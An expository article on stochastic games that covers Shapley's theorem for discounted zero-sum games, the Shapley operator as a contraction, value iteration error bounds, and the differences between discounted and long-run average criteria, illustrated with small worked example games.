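# When stochastic games have equilibria: zero-sum and unichain games under discounted and average reward

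## Stochastic games: states, strategies and equilibrium

In a stochastic game, players act repeatedly, and their actions determine both what each player receives now and how likely each possible situation, called a state, is at the next stage. Two fishing fleets that share one stock of fish are in such a game. A large catch brings in more money today but leaves fewer fish for tomorrow, and neither fleet controls the stock alone. Lloyd Shapley defined the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille describe it in *Stochastic games* (2015) as the first general dynamic model of a game.

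The main question about these games is whether the two players have strategies from which neither wants to deviate when play never ends and the state keeps changing. Such strategies exist in any finite one-round game if the players may randomise. In stochastic games, their existence depends on how the players weigh the future against the present, whether one player's gain is always the other's loss, and which states can lead to which others.

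### The finite model

A stochastic game has a finite set of states. In state s, player 1 picks an action a from a finite list and player 2 simultaneously picks an action b from another. Player 1 then receives r¹(s,a,b), player 2 receives r²(s,a,b), and the next state is s' with probability p(s'|s,a,b). If the two payoffs always sum to zero, the game is zero-sum, and we write r for player 1's payoff, which player 1 tries to maximize and player 2 tries to minimize. All other games are general-sum.

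*A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) sets out in detail the standard model, in which both players know the current state before they choose their actions and see both actions afterwards. At stage t, each player therefore knows the whole history: every past state, every past pair of actions, and the current state.

One of Renault's examples is small enough to keep in mind throughout. Player 1 chooses a row, player 2 chooses a column, and each entry is the payoff to player 1.

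| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, and the players choose again | 1 now and at every later stage |
| **B** | 1 now and at every later stage | 0 now and at every later stage |

The game has three states. Two are absorbing, meaning that play never leaves them. The payoff is always 1 in one and always 0 in the other. In the third state, the players play the game shown in the table, and they stay in that state as long as they play T against L.

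To compare strategies, we need to reduce each infinite stream of payoffs to a single number. Under discounting, stage t gets the weight λ(1−λ)^(t−1), where the discount weight λ lies in (0,1]. The weights sum to 1, so the discounted payoff is on the same scale as the stage payoffs. At λ = 0.1, the first ten stages carry about 65% of the weight. More patient players have a smaller λ. The average criterion uses the long-run mean payoff per stage, which doesn't depend on the payoffs from any finite number of stages.

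The running average may never converge, so a common convention is to use its limit inferior, roughly the lowest level to which it keeps returning. Both players in a zero-sum game must use the same number. Hordijk, Vrieze and Wanrooij (1976), in *Semi-Markov strategies in stochastic games*, give a one-state game with stage payoffs of 1, −1 and 0 to player 1, and the opposite to player 2. If each player instead counts the *highest* level to which their own average keeps returning, both can get an average of 1 by cooperating on ever longer alternating blocks of 1s and −1s, even though their stage payoffs always sum to zero.

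### Three classes of strategy

A strategy is a complete rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. The most general kind is a history-dependent strategy, in which the action probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov strategy uses only the current state and the stage number. A stationary strategy uses only the current state, so the player chooses with the same probabilities on every visit to a given state. A strategy is pure if it involves no randomness.

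Stationary strategies can be much simpler to specify than history-dependent ones. In a game with two states and two actions per player in each, a stationary strategy consists of two probabilities, one per state. At stage 10, a history-dependent strategy may have to cover 8⁹ histories, more than 134 million, because each of the nine earlier stages can end in any of four action pairs and two next states. Vrieze, in *Stochastic Games and Stationary Strategies*, gives this simplicity as a reason to prefer stationary strategies where they are good enough.

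A player can draw one complete deterministic plan at the start or randomise afresh at each stage. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, points out that the choice makes no difference in these games. Because the players remember everything they knew and did, a theorem of Harold Kuhn guarantees that every strategy of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that produces the same probabilities over plays.

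### The value of a matrix game

A matrix game is a zero-sum game with one state and one stage. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and player 2 pays player 1 the entry where they meet. The theory starts from John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, which Thuijsman states in *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*. Every finite matrix A has a unique number val(A) such that player 1 can randomise over rows to expect at least val(A) whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can randomise over columns to keep player 1's expected payoff to at most val(A) whatever player 1 does. If x and y are the two players' probability vectors, then max_x min_y xAy = min_y max_x xAy, so neither player does worse by having to commit to probabilities first.

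Sometimes no randomness is necessary. If some entry is the smallest in its row and the largest in its column, it is a saddle point, and its size is the value. A 2×2 matrix without a saddle point has a simple formula. Let the top row be a₁₁, a₁₂ and the bottom row a₂₁, a₂₂. Player 1 wants a probability q of playing the top row that gives the same expected payoff against either column:

q·a₁₁ + (1−q)·a₂₁ = q·a₁₂ + (1−q)·a₂₂.

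With D = a₁₁ + a₂₂ − a₁₂ − a₂₁, solving this gives

- probability of the top row: (a₂₂ − a₂₁)/D
- probability of the left column: (a₂₂ − a₁₂)/D
- value: (a₁₁a₂₂ − a₁₂a₂₁)/D

For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (1, 2), D is 4. Player 1 plays the top row a quarter of the time, player 2 plays each column half the time, and the value is 6/4 = 1.5. The check for a saddle point has to come first, because the formula can give a wrong answer when there is one. With rows (4, 2) and (1, 0), the entry 2 is a saddle point, so the value is 2. The formula would give −2, which is lower than every entry in the matrix, and a probability of −1 for the top row.

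The values of stochastic games are built from the values of matrix games. If the players of Renault's game stop after one stage, they play the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), whose value is 1/2. If they stop after two, the top-left entry becomes 0 + 1/2, because the remaining stage is worth 1/2, and the other entries double. The rows are then (1/2, 2) and (2, 0), and the value is 8/7, or 4/7 per stage. Using Renault's general recursion, the value per stage is about 0.75 for ten stages and tends to 1 as the number of stages grows.

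### Value, optimal strategies and Nash equilibrium

The value of a stochastic game has the same meaning as the value of a matrix. For a given starting state and way of evaluating payoffs, it is a number v such that player 1 can guarantee a payoff of at least v and player 2 can keep player 1's payoff from exceeding v, each either exactly or to within any small ε > 0. A player's strategy is optimal if it guarantees v exactly, and ε-optimal if it guarantees v to within ε.

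A Nash equilibrium is a strategy for each player such that no player gains by changing only their own. In a zero-sum game, the equilibria are exactly the pairs of optimal strategies. To prove this, suppose the game has value v, and σ is optimal for player 1 and τ for player 2. Then σ guarantees player 1 at least v and τ holds player 1 to at most v, so the payoff under (σ,τ) is exactly v and neither player gains by deviating alone. Conversely, suppose (σ,τ) is an equilibrium with payoff v. Player 2 cannot push the payoff below v against σ, so player 1 guarantees v with σ. Player 1 cannot push it above v against τ, so player 2 guarantees v with τ. Therefore v is the value and both strategies are optimal.

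It follows that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoffs, and that either player can switch from one equilibrium strategy to another without coordinating. General-sum games need not have either property. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite one-round game has at least one equilibrium, but there may be several. For example, two friends who only want to meet can have one equilibrium where both go to the café and another where both go to the cinema, with different payoffs. If one plays the café equilibrium and the other plays the cinema equilibrium, they miss each other.

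Hordijk and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If, for every ε > 0, a zero-sum game has a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, then the game has a value. The existence of an exact equilibrium is a stronger condition, because a game may have a value that a player can approach but not guarantee.

Renault's game under the average criterion is a case of this. Let player 1 play B with a small probability ε at every stage, and T otherwise. If player 2 chooses R, then with probability 1−ε play ends up in the state where the payoff is 1. If player 2 keeps choosing L, player 1 will eventually play B and get 1 forever after. This takes 1/ε stages on average, but the wait doesn't affect the long-run average payoff. So player 1 guarantees 1−ε for every ε > 0. No payoff exceeds 1, so the value is 1.

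No strategy guarantees player 1 the full payoff of 1. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze (2002), in *Optimality in different strategy classes in zero-sum stochastic games*, prove this for the same game with the columns swapped. Against any strategy of player 1, player 2 can choose L for as long as that strategy plays T with certainty, and switch to R at the first stage where B has positive probability. If that stage never comes, player 1 gets 0 forever. If it does, there is a positive chance that B is played against R, and player 1 then gets 0 forever. Player 1 expects less than 1 in both cases. The game therefore has no equilibrium, although it has strategies arbitrarily close to optimal.

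A second game from Flesch and colleagues differs from the first in its bottom row:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, and the players choose again | 1 now and at every later stage |
| **B** | 1, and the players choose again | 0, and the players choose again |

Again the value is 1, and again no stationary strategy guarantees it. If player 1 always plays B, player 2 can play R forever and player 1 gets 0. If player 1 plays T with a fixed positive probability, player 2 can play L forever and player 1 loses that fraction of the stages. But player 1 has an optimal Markov strategy, which is to play T with probability 1/n at stage n. Because these probabilities tend to zero, the average loss against L also tends to zero. Because their sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, if player 2 plays R at some steady fraction of the stages, then with probability 1 player 1 plays T at one of those stages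 and gets 1 forever after.

According to Flesch and colleagues, under the average criterion, a player who has any optimal strategy also has an optimal Markov strategy, and has stationary ε-optimal strategies for every ε > 0. Memory of past actions is therefore never needed for exact optimality, but it can be needed to get within ε of the value in games where no optimal strategy exists.

### What happens in the long run

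When both players use stationary strategies x and y, the states follow a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. Let P be its transition matrix, whose entry in row s and column s' is the probability of moving from s to s' in one stage. The entries of Pⁿ are the probabilities of moving from one state to another in n stages. Let r(x,y) be the vector of expected stage payoffs, one for each state.

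In a finite Markov chain, a recurrent class is a set of states that play never leaves after entering, and in which every state can be reached from every other. A state outside all recurrent classes is transient. Play may visit it a few times but eventually leaves it for good. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class.

Each recurrent class has a unique stationary distribution, which gives each of its states a probability such that if the current state has that distribution, so does the next. These probabilities are also the long-run shares of time that play spends in each state of the class. To describe all starting states together, let Q be the limit of the averages (I + P + … + P^(N−1))/N as N grows, where I is the identity matrix. The averaging is necessary because the powers of P may not converge. In a chain that alternates between two states, for example, Pⁿ alternates between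 I and P, while every entry of the averages converges to one half. *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* (Neyman) gives the classical theorem that Q always exists.

The average reward is then Q·r(x,y), with one number for each starting state. The discounted payoff is λ(I − (1−λ)P)⁻¹·r(x,y), which converges to the average reward as λ falls to 0 with the strategies held fixed.

The columns of Q for transient states contain only zeros, because the share of time play spends in those states tends to zero. Rows that belong to the same recurrent class are identical, and each is the stationary distribution of that class. The row of a transient state is a mixture of these stationary distributions, weighted by the probability that play starting from that state ends up in each class.

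Three states are enough to see why this matters. Suppose that from state 1 play stays put with probability 1/2, moves to state 2 with probability 1/3, and moves to state 3 with probability 1/6. States 2 and 3 are absorbing, so each is a recurrent class by itself, and state 1 is transient. Play that leaves state 1 is twice as likely to go to state 2 as to state 3, which gives

| Start | Long-run share in 1 | Share in 2 | Share in 3 | Average reward |
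|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| State 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| State 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

for stage payoffs of 5, 3 and 0 in the three states. The payoff of 5 has no effect on any of the averages. The starting state has a permanent effect, and even from state 1 the average of 2 is only an expectation: any single play has a long-run average of either 3 or 0.

If we change one row so that play moves from state 3 to state 2 with probability 1/10, state 3 becomes transient, state 2 is the only recurrent class, and the average reward is 3 from every start. In a game, the players' choices determine the rows, so a change of strategy can merge or split recurrent classes. A game is called unichain if every pair of stationary strategies produces exactly one recurrent class.

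### One player against a fixed strategy

In an equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating, even to a strategy that depends on the whole history. There are too many possible deviations to check one at a time, but this isn't necessary for stationary strategies.

If player 2 commits to a stationary strategy y, player 1 faces a Markov decision process, which is a stochastic game with a single player. In this process, action a in state s has expected payoff r(s,a,y), the average of r(s,a,b) over player 2's random choice of b, and its transition probabilities p(s'|s,a,y) are averaged in the same way.

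David Blackwell proved in 1962 that in a finite Markov decision process some pure stationary strategy is best among all strategies, from every starting state at once. Neyman's proof for the discounted case begins with the equation

w(s) = max over a of [λ r(s,a,y) + (1−λ) Σ p(s'|s,a,y) w(s')],

which has exactly one solution w. Whatever player 1 does at stage t, and for whatever reason, the expectation of λ times the current payoff plus (1−λ) times w at the next state is at most w at the current state. Multiply this inequality by (1−λ)^(t−1) and add up over all stages. The w terms cancel in successive pairs, and what is left is that the discounted payoff is at most w at the starting state. A player who takes a maximising action in every state turns each inequality into an equality and gets exactly w. That rule is pure and stationary.

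The discounted payoffs also lead to an optimal strategy for the average criterion. Each of the finitely many pure stationary strategies has a discounted payoff that is a ratio of two polynomials in λ, and any two such ratios either coincide or cross finitely often. So the ranking of these strategies is fixed for all λ below some λ₀, and one pure stationary strategy is best for all such λ. Neyman shows that this strategy is also best for the long-run average, in the strong sense that the expected limit inferior of its running average is at least the expected limit *superior* of the running average under any other strategy. Over any finite number of stages, its expected total falls short of the best possible total by at most a constant independent of the number of stages.

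This reduces an infinite search to a finite one. In a game with three states and two actions per state, each player has eight pure stationary strategies. We can test whether a stationary pair (x,y) is an equilibrium from every starting state by comparing x with player 1's eight against y, and y with player 2's eight against x. If none of them does better, no history-dependent deviation does either. The argument doesn't depend on the zero-sum assumption, and it works for any number of players as long as all but one play stationary strategies.

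Hordijk and colleagues extend part of this to opponents whose strategies vary with the stage number, even with countably many states and actions. Against Markov opponents, a player can replace any history-dependent strategy with one that uses only the starting state, the current state and the stage number, without changing any player's expected payoff at any stage. The new strategy matches the original's action frequencies, so if the original leads to action a in 30% of the cases in which play is in state s at stage t, the player now chooses a with probability 0.3 there.

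The reduction can be used to check whether stationary strategies form an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that such an equilibrium exists. In Renault's game, player 1 can get exactly 1 against any fixed stationary strategy of player 2 by always playing T if player 2 ever plays R, and always playing B if player 2 only plays L. But no single strategy guarantees player 1 a payoff of 1 against all of them. The reduction also works only if player 2 doesn't react to past actions. If player 2 punishes certain past actions, the current state no longer contains everything relevant to player 1's choice, and a best reply may have to depend on the history.

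Whether stationary equilibria exist in the first place depends on the payoffs and on the criterion, which gives four cases with rather different problems.

| | Discounted payoff | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Zero-sum** | Does the game have a value for every λ, and can both players guarantee it exactly with stationary strategies? | Does a value still exist when no finite stretch of play counts, and how much must the players remember to come close to it? |
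| **General-sum** | Is there a stationary Nash equilibrium for every λ? | Is there an equilibrium, exact or approximate, and does it rely on threats to punish deviations? |

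## Zero-sum games with discounting: Shapley's theorem

Shapley proved in 1953 that a discounted zero-sum game has a value for every λ, and that both players can guarantee it exactly with stationary strategies. There is therefore always a pair of stationary strategies that is an equilibrium from every starting state. The proof is short and also gives a way to compute the value.

### The theorem in its original form

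In Shapley's model, play eventually stops by itself, and payments are not discounted. When the players choose actions a and b in state s, player 2 pays player 1 r(s,a,b). The game then ends with probability q(s,a,b), which is positive for every state and every pair of actions. Otherwise, play continues in the same state or another one. Player 1 wants to maximise the expected total payment.

The expected total payment is always finite, and *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021) follows the original argument for this. Because there are finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest stopping probability q > 0, and play reaches stage t with probability at most (1−q)^(t−1). If no single payment is larger than M, the expected total is at most M + (1−q)M + (1−q)²M + … = M/q. For example, with payments of up to 2 and a stopping probability of at least 0.1, nobody can expect to win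 more than 20.

Let p(s'|s,a,b) be the probability that the game continues and moves to s', so that these probabilities add up to 1 − q(s,a,b). Shapley proved two statements:

1. The game has a value w(s) from every starting state s, and these values are the only solution of the equations w(s) = val[r(s,a,b) + Σ p(s'|s,a,b) w(s')], with one equation per state.
2. If a player chooses actions in each state s according to an optimal mix for the matrix in that state's equation, the resulting stationary strategy is optimal in the whole game.

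The equations are circular because the matrices depend on the values we use them to find. The first statement guarantees that exactly one set of values satisfies the equations.

### Why stopping is the same as discounting

Suppose the stopping probability is λ in every state and for every pair of actions. Then play reaches stage t with probability (1−λ)^(t−1), whatever the players do. The expected total payoff is the sum over t of (1−λ)^(t−1) times the expected stage-t payoff in a game that never stops. This is the discounted payoff divided by λ. Dividing every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change which strategies are optimal, so the two games differ only in scale. At λ = 0.1, the stopping game lasts ten stages on average, and its value is ten times the discounted value.

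If the stopping probability varies, *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces* (Vrieze, 1987) treats the game as having a discount that depends on the current state and actions. We can also turn it into a game with a constant discount by adding one state. Let q < 1 be the smallest stopping probability. We set λ = q, divide the original transition probabilities by 1−q, and add an absorbing state with zero payoffs, which the players enter with probability (q(s,a,b) − q)/(1−q). The chance of still collecting payments at any stage is unchanged, so the totals are also unchanged.

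In the discounted form, the theorem is that for every λ in (0,1], the values v(s) are the only solution of

v(s) = val[λ r(s,a,b) + (1−λ) Σ p(s'|s,a,b) v(s')] for every state s,

where the transition probabilities now add up to 1. Optimal mixes in these matrices again give optimal stationary strategies.

### The Shapley operator

The proof starts with a simpler problem. Suppose that both players know what the rest of the game will be worth from the next stage on, namely f(s') if the next state is s'. Here f can be any list of numbers, one per state. The players then face an ordinary matrix game in state s, with entries

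λ r(s,a,b) + (1−λ) Σ p(s'|s,a,b) f(s').

By von Neumann's theorem, this matrix has a value. Computing that value for every state turns the list f into a new list, Φ(f). The map Φ is the discounted Shapley operator. In *Discounted Stochastic Games*, Sorin first defines the operator without discounting, as Ψ(f)(s) = val[r(s,a,b) + Σ p(s'|s,a,b) f(s')], and then obtains the discounted one from Φ(f) = λΨ((1−λ)f/λ).

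In this notation, the theorem's equation is v = Φ(v). A fixed point of Φ is a list that Φ leaves unchanged, and we need to show that Φ has exactly one.

This follows from two properties of matrix games. Raising entries of a matrix never lowers its value, and adding the same constant to every entry raises the value by that constant. By the first property, if f ≤ g in every state, then Φ(f) ≤ Φ(g) in every state. Adding d to every f(s') adds (1−λ)d to every matrix entry, because the transition probabilities sum to 1, so by the second property it adds (1−λ)d to Φ(f).

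Now take any two lists f and g, and let d be the largest difference between them in any state. Then f ≤ g + d everywhere, so

Φ(f) ≤ Φ(g + d) = Φ(g) + (1−λ)d.

The same argument with f and g swapped gives Φ(g) ≤ Φ(f) + (1−λ)d. So after one application of Φ, the two lists differ by at most (1−λ)d in any state. At λ = 0.1, for example, two lists up to 5 apart end up at most 4.5 apart. Φ is therefore a contraction, a map that multiplies every distance by at most a fixed factor below 1.

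By Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem, every contraction of this kind has exactly one fixed point. If we apply Φ repeatedly, starting from any list, each step is at most 1−λ times as long as the one before. The total length of the remaining steps therefore shrinks to zero, and the lists converge to a fixed point. This fixed point is unique because applying Φ to two fixed points a distance d apart would leave them d apart, while the contraction requires the new distance to be at most (1−λ)d, which is only possible if d = 0.

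Because the fixed point is unique, we can sometimes find the value by guessing it and checking the guess. *Stochastic Games with Infinitely Many Strategies* (Takahashi, 1962) gives an example. If the stage payoffs in each state form a matrix with value 0, the whole game has value 0, no matter how play moves between the states. In the discounted version, setting f = 0 in every state reduces the matrices to λ times the stage payoffs. These matrices all have value 0, so f = 0 is the fixed point.

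### Optimal against every strategy

So far v is only the solution of an equation. We still have to show that the players can guarantee v in the infinite game, where an opponent may use the entire history.

Let player 1 use in each state s an optimal mix x(s) for the matrix game with f = v. Since that matrix has value v(s), for every action b of player 2 we have

λ r(s,x(s),b) + (1−λ) Σ p(s'|s,x(s),b) v(s') ≥ v(s).

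Player 2 may choose b in a very complicated way, for instance by counting how often player 1 has played each action. But whatever the history is, player 2 ends up choosing some action, or some mix of actions, without seeing player 1's current choice. The inequality holds for each action, so it holds for every mix of them. If r_t is the payoff at stage t and s_t is the state, then after every history

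E[λ r_t + (1−λ) v(s_(t+1))] ≥ v(s_t),

where E is the expectation given that history.

Summing the inequalities over the stages with weights (1−λ)^(t−1), as in the one-player argument, cancels every v term except the first, so player 1 guarantees v(s_1). If player 2 plays the optimal mixes of the same matrix games, the inequalities reverse, and player 1 can get at most v(s_1). Therefore v is the value, and both stationary strategies are optimal.

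Shapley cuts the game off after t stages, in an argument that Kalogiannis reproduces for stopping games. At the end of the last stage, player 1 receives a bonus equal to the value of the state that would have come next. In this finite game, the optimal mixed actions guarantee exactly the value. Removing the bonus and letting play continue changes the result by at most a constant times (1−q)^t, which goes to zero as t grows.

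According to Takahashi, Shapley's players used only stationary strategies. He showed that the value stays the same if they may vary their play with the stage number. He counted "state i at stage n" as a separate position, so that a strategy that changes over time is stationary in a larger game with infinitely many positions. The summation above also covers opponents who react to past actions.

Sorin shows that if a player's mix in each state is only ε-optimal for that state's matrix game, the stationary strategy is ε/λ-optimal in the stochastic game. The player may lose ε at every stage, and the losses have weights 1, 1−λ, (1−λ)² and so on, which add up to 1/λ. A more patient player, with a smaller λ, therefore needs more accurate mixes. At λ = 0.01, a player who makes an error of 0.001 in each matrix game could lose as much as 0.1 overall.

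### No assumption about which states lead where

The only facts the proof uses about the transition probabilities are that they are nonnegative and sum to 1. It doesn't matter whether play can return to a state, whether there are absorbing states, or how many recurrent classes the players' strategies produce. The factor 1−λ comes entirely from discounting.

We can test this on Renault's game, in which player 1 has no optimal strategy under the average criterion. Its two absorbing states have discounted values of 1 and 0. Let v be the value of the remaining state. The matrix for that state has rows ((1−λ)v, 1) and (1, 0), since T against L pays nothing now and leads back to the same state. The formula for 2×2 games gives

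v = 1/(2 − (1−λ)v).

The solution between 0 and 1 is v = 1/(1+√λ), which Renault also gives. Player 1 plays T with probability v and B with probability 1−v. At λ = 0.01, the value is about 0.909 and player 1 plays B about 9% of the time.

Discounting penalizes waiting for B, so every λ now has a best probability. At λ = 0.0001, it is about 1%.

### The rest game

In Renault's game, play can leave the first state only once. In the next game, the players keep returning to it. We call this the rest game because player 1's best payoff is followed by a stage in which nothing happens. In state 1, the payoffs and moves are as follows.

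| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, then go to state 2 | 0, then stay in state 1 |
| **B** | 0, then stay in state 1 | 1, then stay in state 1 |

In state 2, the payoff is 0 whatever the players do, and play returns to state 1.

Write c = 1−λ and let v be the value of state 1. State 2 pays nothing and leads back to state 1, so its value is cv. In state 1, the matrix of the theorem is therefore

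| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2λ + c²v | cv |
| **B** | cv | λ + cv |

and v must equal its value. To simplify, subtract cv from every entry. The value of the matrix falls by cv, from v to v − cv = λv. The top-left entry is now 2λ + c²v − cv, which is λ(2 − cv), the bottom-right entry is λ, and the other two are 0. After dividing everything by λ, we get

v = val of the matrix with rows (2 − cv, 0) and (0, 1).

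The number 2 − cv is the payoff of 2 minus what player 1 loses by having to spend a stage in state 2. This matrix has no saddle point, so the formula for 2×2 games gives

v = (2 − cv)/(3 − cv),

and multiplying out gives the quadratic equation

cv² − (3+c)v + 2 = 0.

For c > 0 it has two solutions, but one of them is larger than 2, and no payoff in the game exceeds 2. The value is therefore the smaller solution:

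v = [3 + c − √(c² − 2c + 9)]/(2c).

The same formula for 2×2 games gives player 1's probability of T as 1/(3 − cv). By symmetry, player 2 plays L with the same probability. The equation for v implies that this probability equals 1 − v.

| λ | Value of state 1 | Value of state 2 | Probability of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.628 | 0.314 | 0.372 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.535 | 0.406 |
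| 0.01 | 0.587 | 0.581 | 0.413 |

At λ = 1, only the first stage counts, so the rest after T against L does not lower player 1's payoff. As λ falls, the rest matters more and the value of state 1 decreases toward 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586. Player 1 plays T *more* often even though T against L becomes less attractive, because player 1 chooses the probability that makes player 2 indifferent between L and R. When T against L hurts player 2 less, player 1 needs to play T more often to keep player 2 from always choosing L.

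It is easy to check directly that the strategy is optimal. At λ = 0.1, suppose player 1 plays T with probability x = 0.4057 on every visit to state 1. If player 2 always plays R, then play never leaves state 1 and player 1 expects 1 − x = 0.594 at every stage. If player 2 always plays L, the payoff u satisfies

u = x(0.2 + 0.81u) + (1−x)(0.9u),

which also gives u = 0.594. These are the only two pure stationary replies, so no reply at all does better for player 2. If player 1 ignored the future and played T with probability 1/3, as is right when λ = 1, player 2 could answer with L every time and hold the payoff to 0.513.

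### Value iteration

In a game with many states, we usually can't solve the equations by hand, but we can approximate the solution by value iteration. We start with any list v_0 and compute v_1 = Φ(v_0), v_2 = Φ(v_1) and so on. These lists converge to the solution because Φ is a contraction. Each round requires the value of one matrix game per state, which a linear program can find. If we start from zero, v_n is the discounted value of the game in which only the first n stages count.

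Since each round multiplies the largest error by at most 1−λ,

largest error of v_n ≤ (1−λ)^n × largest error of v_0.

At λ = 0.1, it takes 44 rounds to cut the error a hundredfold, because 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. It takes 7 rounds at λ = 0.5 and 459 at λ = 0.01. For small λ, the number is about 4.6/λ, so halving λ, which makes the players more patient, roughly doubles the number of rounds. This bound can't be improved in general, because if the starting list is too high by the same amount in every state, each round multiplies the error by exactly 1−λ.

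We don't know the error of v_0 when we start, but the rounds themselves provide a bound. The error of v_n is at most 1−λ times the error of v_(n−1), and the error of v_(n−1) is at most the error of v_n plus the last change. Rearranging gives

largest error of v_n ≤ ((1−λ)/λ) × largest change between v_(n−1) and v_n.

*Discrete-Time Zero-Sum Markov Games with Control, Stopping, and State-Dependent Discounting* (2026) also uses the difference between successive rounds to bound the error, but in more general games where the discount depends on the state. The action sets must be finite for the linear programs but not for the error bound.

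For the rest game at λ = 0.1, starting from zero, the first three rounds give the following numbers.

| Round | State 1 | State 2 | Probability of T used in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.118 | 0.060 | 0.417 |
| 3 | 0.166 | 0.107 | 0.404 |
| Exact | 0.594 | 0.535 | 0.406 |

The largest change in round 3 is 0.0478, so the error is at most 9 × 0.0478 = 0.430. The true error is 0.428, just under this bound, and the values are still far too low after three rounds.

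The strategy, however, is already nearly optimal. If player 1 plays T with probability 0.404 forever, player 2 can hold the payoff to 0.593, about 0.002 below the value. The strategy does this well because the errors in the two states' values are almost equal. An equal error in every state shifts all the entries of a matrix by the same amount, which doesn't change the optimal mix. The optimal mix therefore depends only on the differences between the states' values, and in this game the differences converge long before the values do.

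We can't count on that in every game. If f is within δ of the true values v, a mix that is optimal for the matrix built from f is within 2(1−λ)δ of optimal for the true matrix. Half of this bound comes from the error in the matrix's value, and half from replacing f with v when we evaluate the mix. By Sorin's result, the strategy then loses at most 2(1−λ)δ/λ in the stochastic game. At λ = 0.1 that is 18δ, so knowing the values to within 0.01 only guarantees a strategy within 0.18 of optimal.

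### Irrational values from whole numbers

The rest game has integer payoffs and deterministic transitions, but at λ = 1/2 the value of state 1 is (7 − √33)/2, which is irrational. Vrieze gives another small example with discount factor 1 − λ = 4/5.

This can't happen in a matrix game with rational entries, or in a one-player game with rational data. In a matrix game, the value comes from solving linear equations. With one player, some pure stationary strategy is optimal, and its discounted payoff also solves linear equations. The rest game gives a quadratic equation because the value appears inside the matrix, and the formula for a 2×2 game multiplies and divides the entries.

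For this to happen, both players must influence where play goes next in some state. In state 1 of the rest game, play moves to state 2 only if player 1 chooses T and player 2 chooses L. Filar, in *Ordered field property for stochastic games when the player who controls transitions*, studied games in which one player controls the transitions in each state, though that player may differ between states. He proved that if the payoffs, transition probabilities and discount factor are rational, then so are the values. For the discounted games in this class, Vrieze gives an algorithm that finds the exact solution in finitely many steps.

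No algorithm that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides can compute the exact value of every discounted game, because these operations turn rational numbers only into rational numbers, and the value can be irrational. An exact method has to describe the value in another way, for example as a particular solution of a polynomial equation. *New algorithms for solving stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2018) gives algorithms that compute exact expressions for the discounted values in time polynomial in the number of pure stationary strategies. With two actions in each of 20 states, each player has more than a million such strategies.

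Approximating the value is easier, but it isn't always fast. Value iteration works well if λ is 0.1, but if λ is one in a trillion, it may need trillions of rounds, even though writing down λ takes only a few digits. *Monotone Contractions* (2024) therefore treats the problem as finding an approximate fixed point of a monotone contraction, such as Φ. Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis had shown that approximating the value is in the class PPAD, which also contains the problem of finding approximate fixed points of general continuous maps. The best algorithms known in 2024 used only the monotonicity of Φ, not the contraction property that Shapley's proof relies on.

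## Average reward and how it differs from discounting

Shapley's proof needs λ > 0, because the factor 1−λ that makes his operator a contraction is 1 at λ = 0. The theorem also fails under the average criterion, since player 1 has no optimal strategy in Renault's game. To see why, we need a more exact definition of the long-run average.

### Variants of the average criterion

Let X_n be player 1's average payoff over the first n stages. If X_n doesn't converge, we can use its limit inferior or its limit superior, the highest level to which it keeps returning. We can also take the expectation before or after the limit. This gives four numbers, always in the same order:

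E[lim inf X_n] ≤ lim inf E[X_n] ≤ lim sup E[X_n] ≤ E[lim sup X_n].

The first and last inequalities follow from Fatou's lemma, a standard result about expectations of limits.

Neyman gives a one-player example in which the order of expectation and limit matters. At each stage the player can take a payoff of 1 or 0. The player tosses a coin at the start and divides time into blocks, with block k running from stage k! to stage (k+1)! − 1. After heads, the player takes 1 in even-numbered blocks and 0 in odd-numbered ones. After tails, the player does the reverse. The expected payoff at every stage is 1/2, so E[X_n] tends to 1/2. But each block is much longer than all the earlier blocks combined, so the average in any single play oscillates forever. After heads, it is at least 0.857 at the end of block 6 and at most 0.125 at the end of block 7. The expected limit inferior is 0 and the expected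 limit superior is 1.

The uniform criterion concerns what a player can guarantee in long finite games. Player 1 uniformly guarantees v if, for every ε > 0, there are a single strategy and a length N such that E[X_n] ≥ v − ε for every n ≥ N, whatever player 2 does. Renault motivates this criterion by considering players who know that the game will be long but not how long.

A strategy can be optimal for the long-run average and still fail this test. In the second game from Flesch and colleagues, player 1 has an optimal strategy that plays T with probability 1/n at stage n. Suppose player 2 plays L for 1,000 stages and R after that. By then player 1 plays T so rarely that it takes a long time to play it against R, and the expected average over the first 2,718 stages is only about 0.63. The average approaches 1 later, but player 2 can instead wait a million stages before switching. The average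 over about 2.7 million stages is then again about 0.63, so no single N works for every delay.

Playing T with a fixed probability of 0.01 is not optimal for the long-run average, because it loses 1% of the stages against L. But it does well uniformly, with an expected average of at least 0.98 in every game of at least 10,000 stages. Over n stages, player 1 expects to lose at most 0.01n in stages where player 2 plays L, and at most 100 in stages where player 2 plays R, since T then soon ends the game in player 1's favour.

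If both players use stationary strategies, the four numbers are equal, because play ends up in some recurrent class, where the running average converges with probability 1 to the average reward of that class. Long finite games also give nearly the same result. The difference between I + P + … + P^(n−1) and nQ stays bounded as n grows, so E[X_n] is within C/n of the average reward, for some constant C that depends on the strategies.

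If a stationary pair is an equilibrium under one of the four averages, it is an equilibrium under all of them. This is because, as shown earlier, it is enough to check pure stationary deviations, and the four averages are equal for those.

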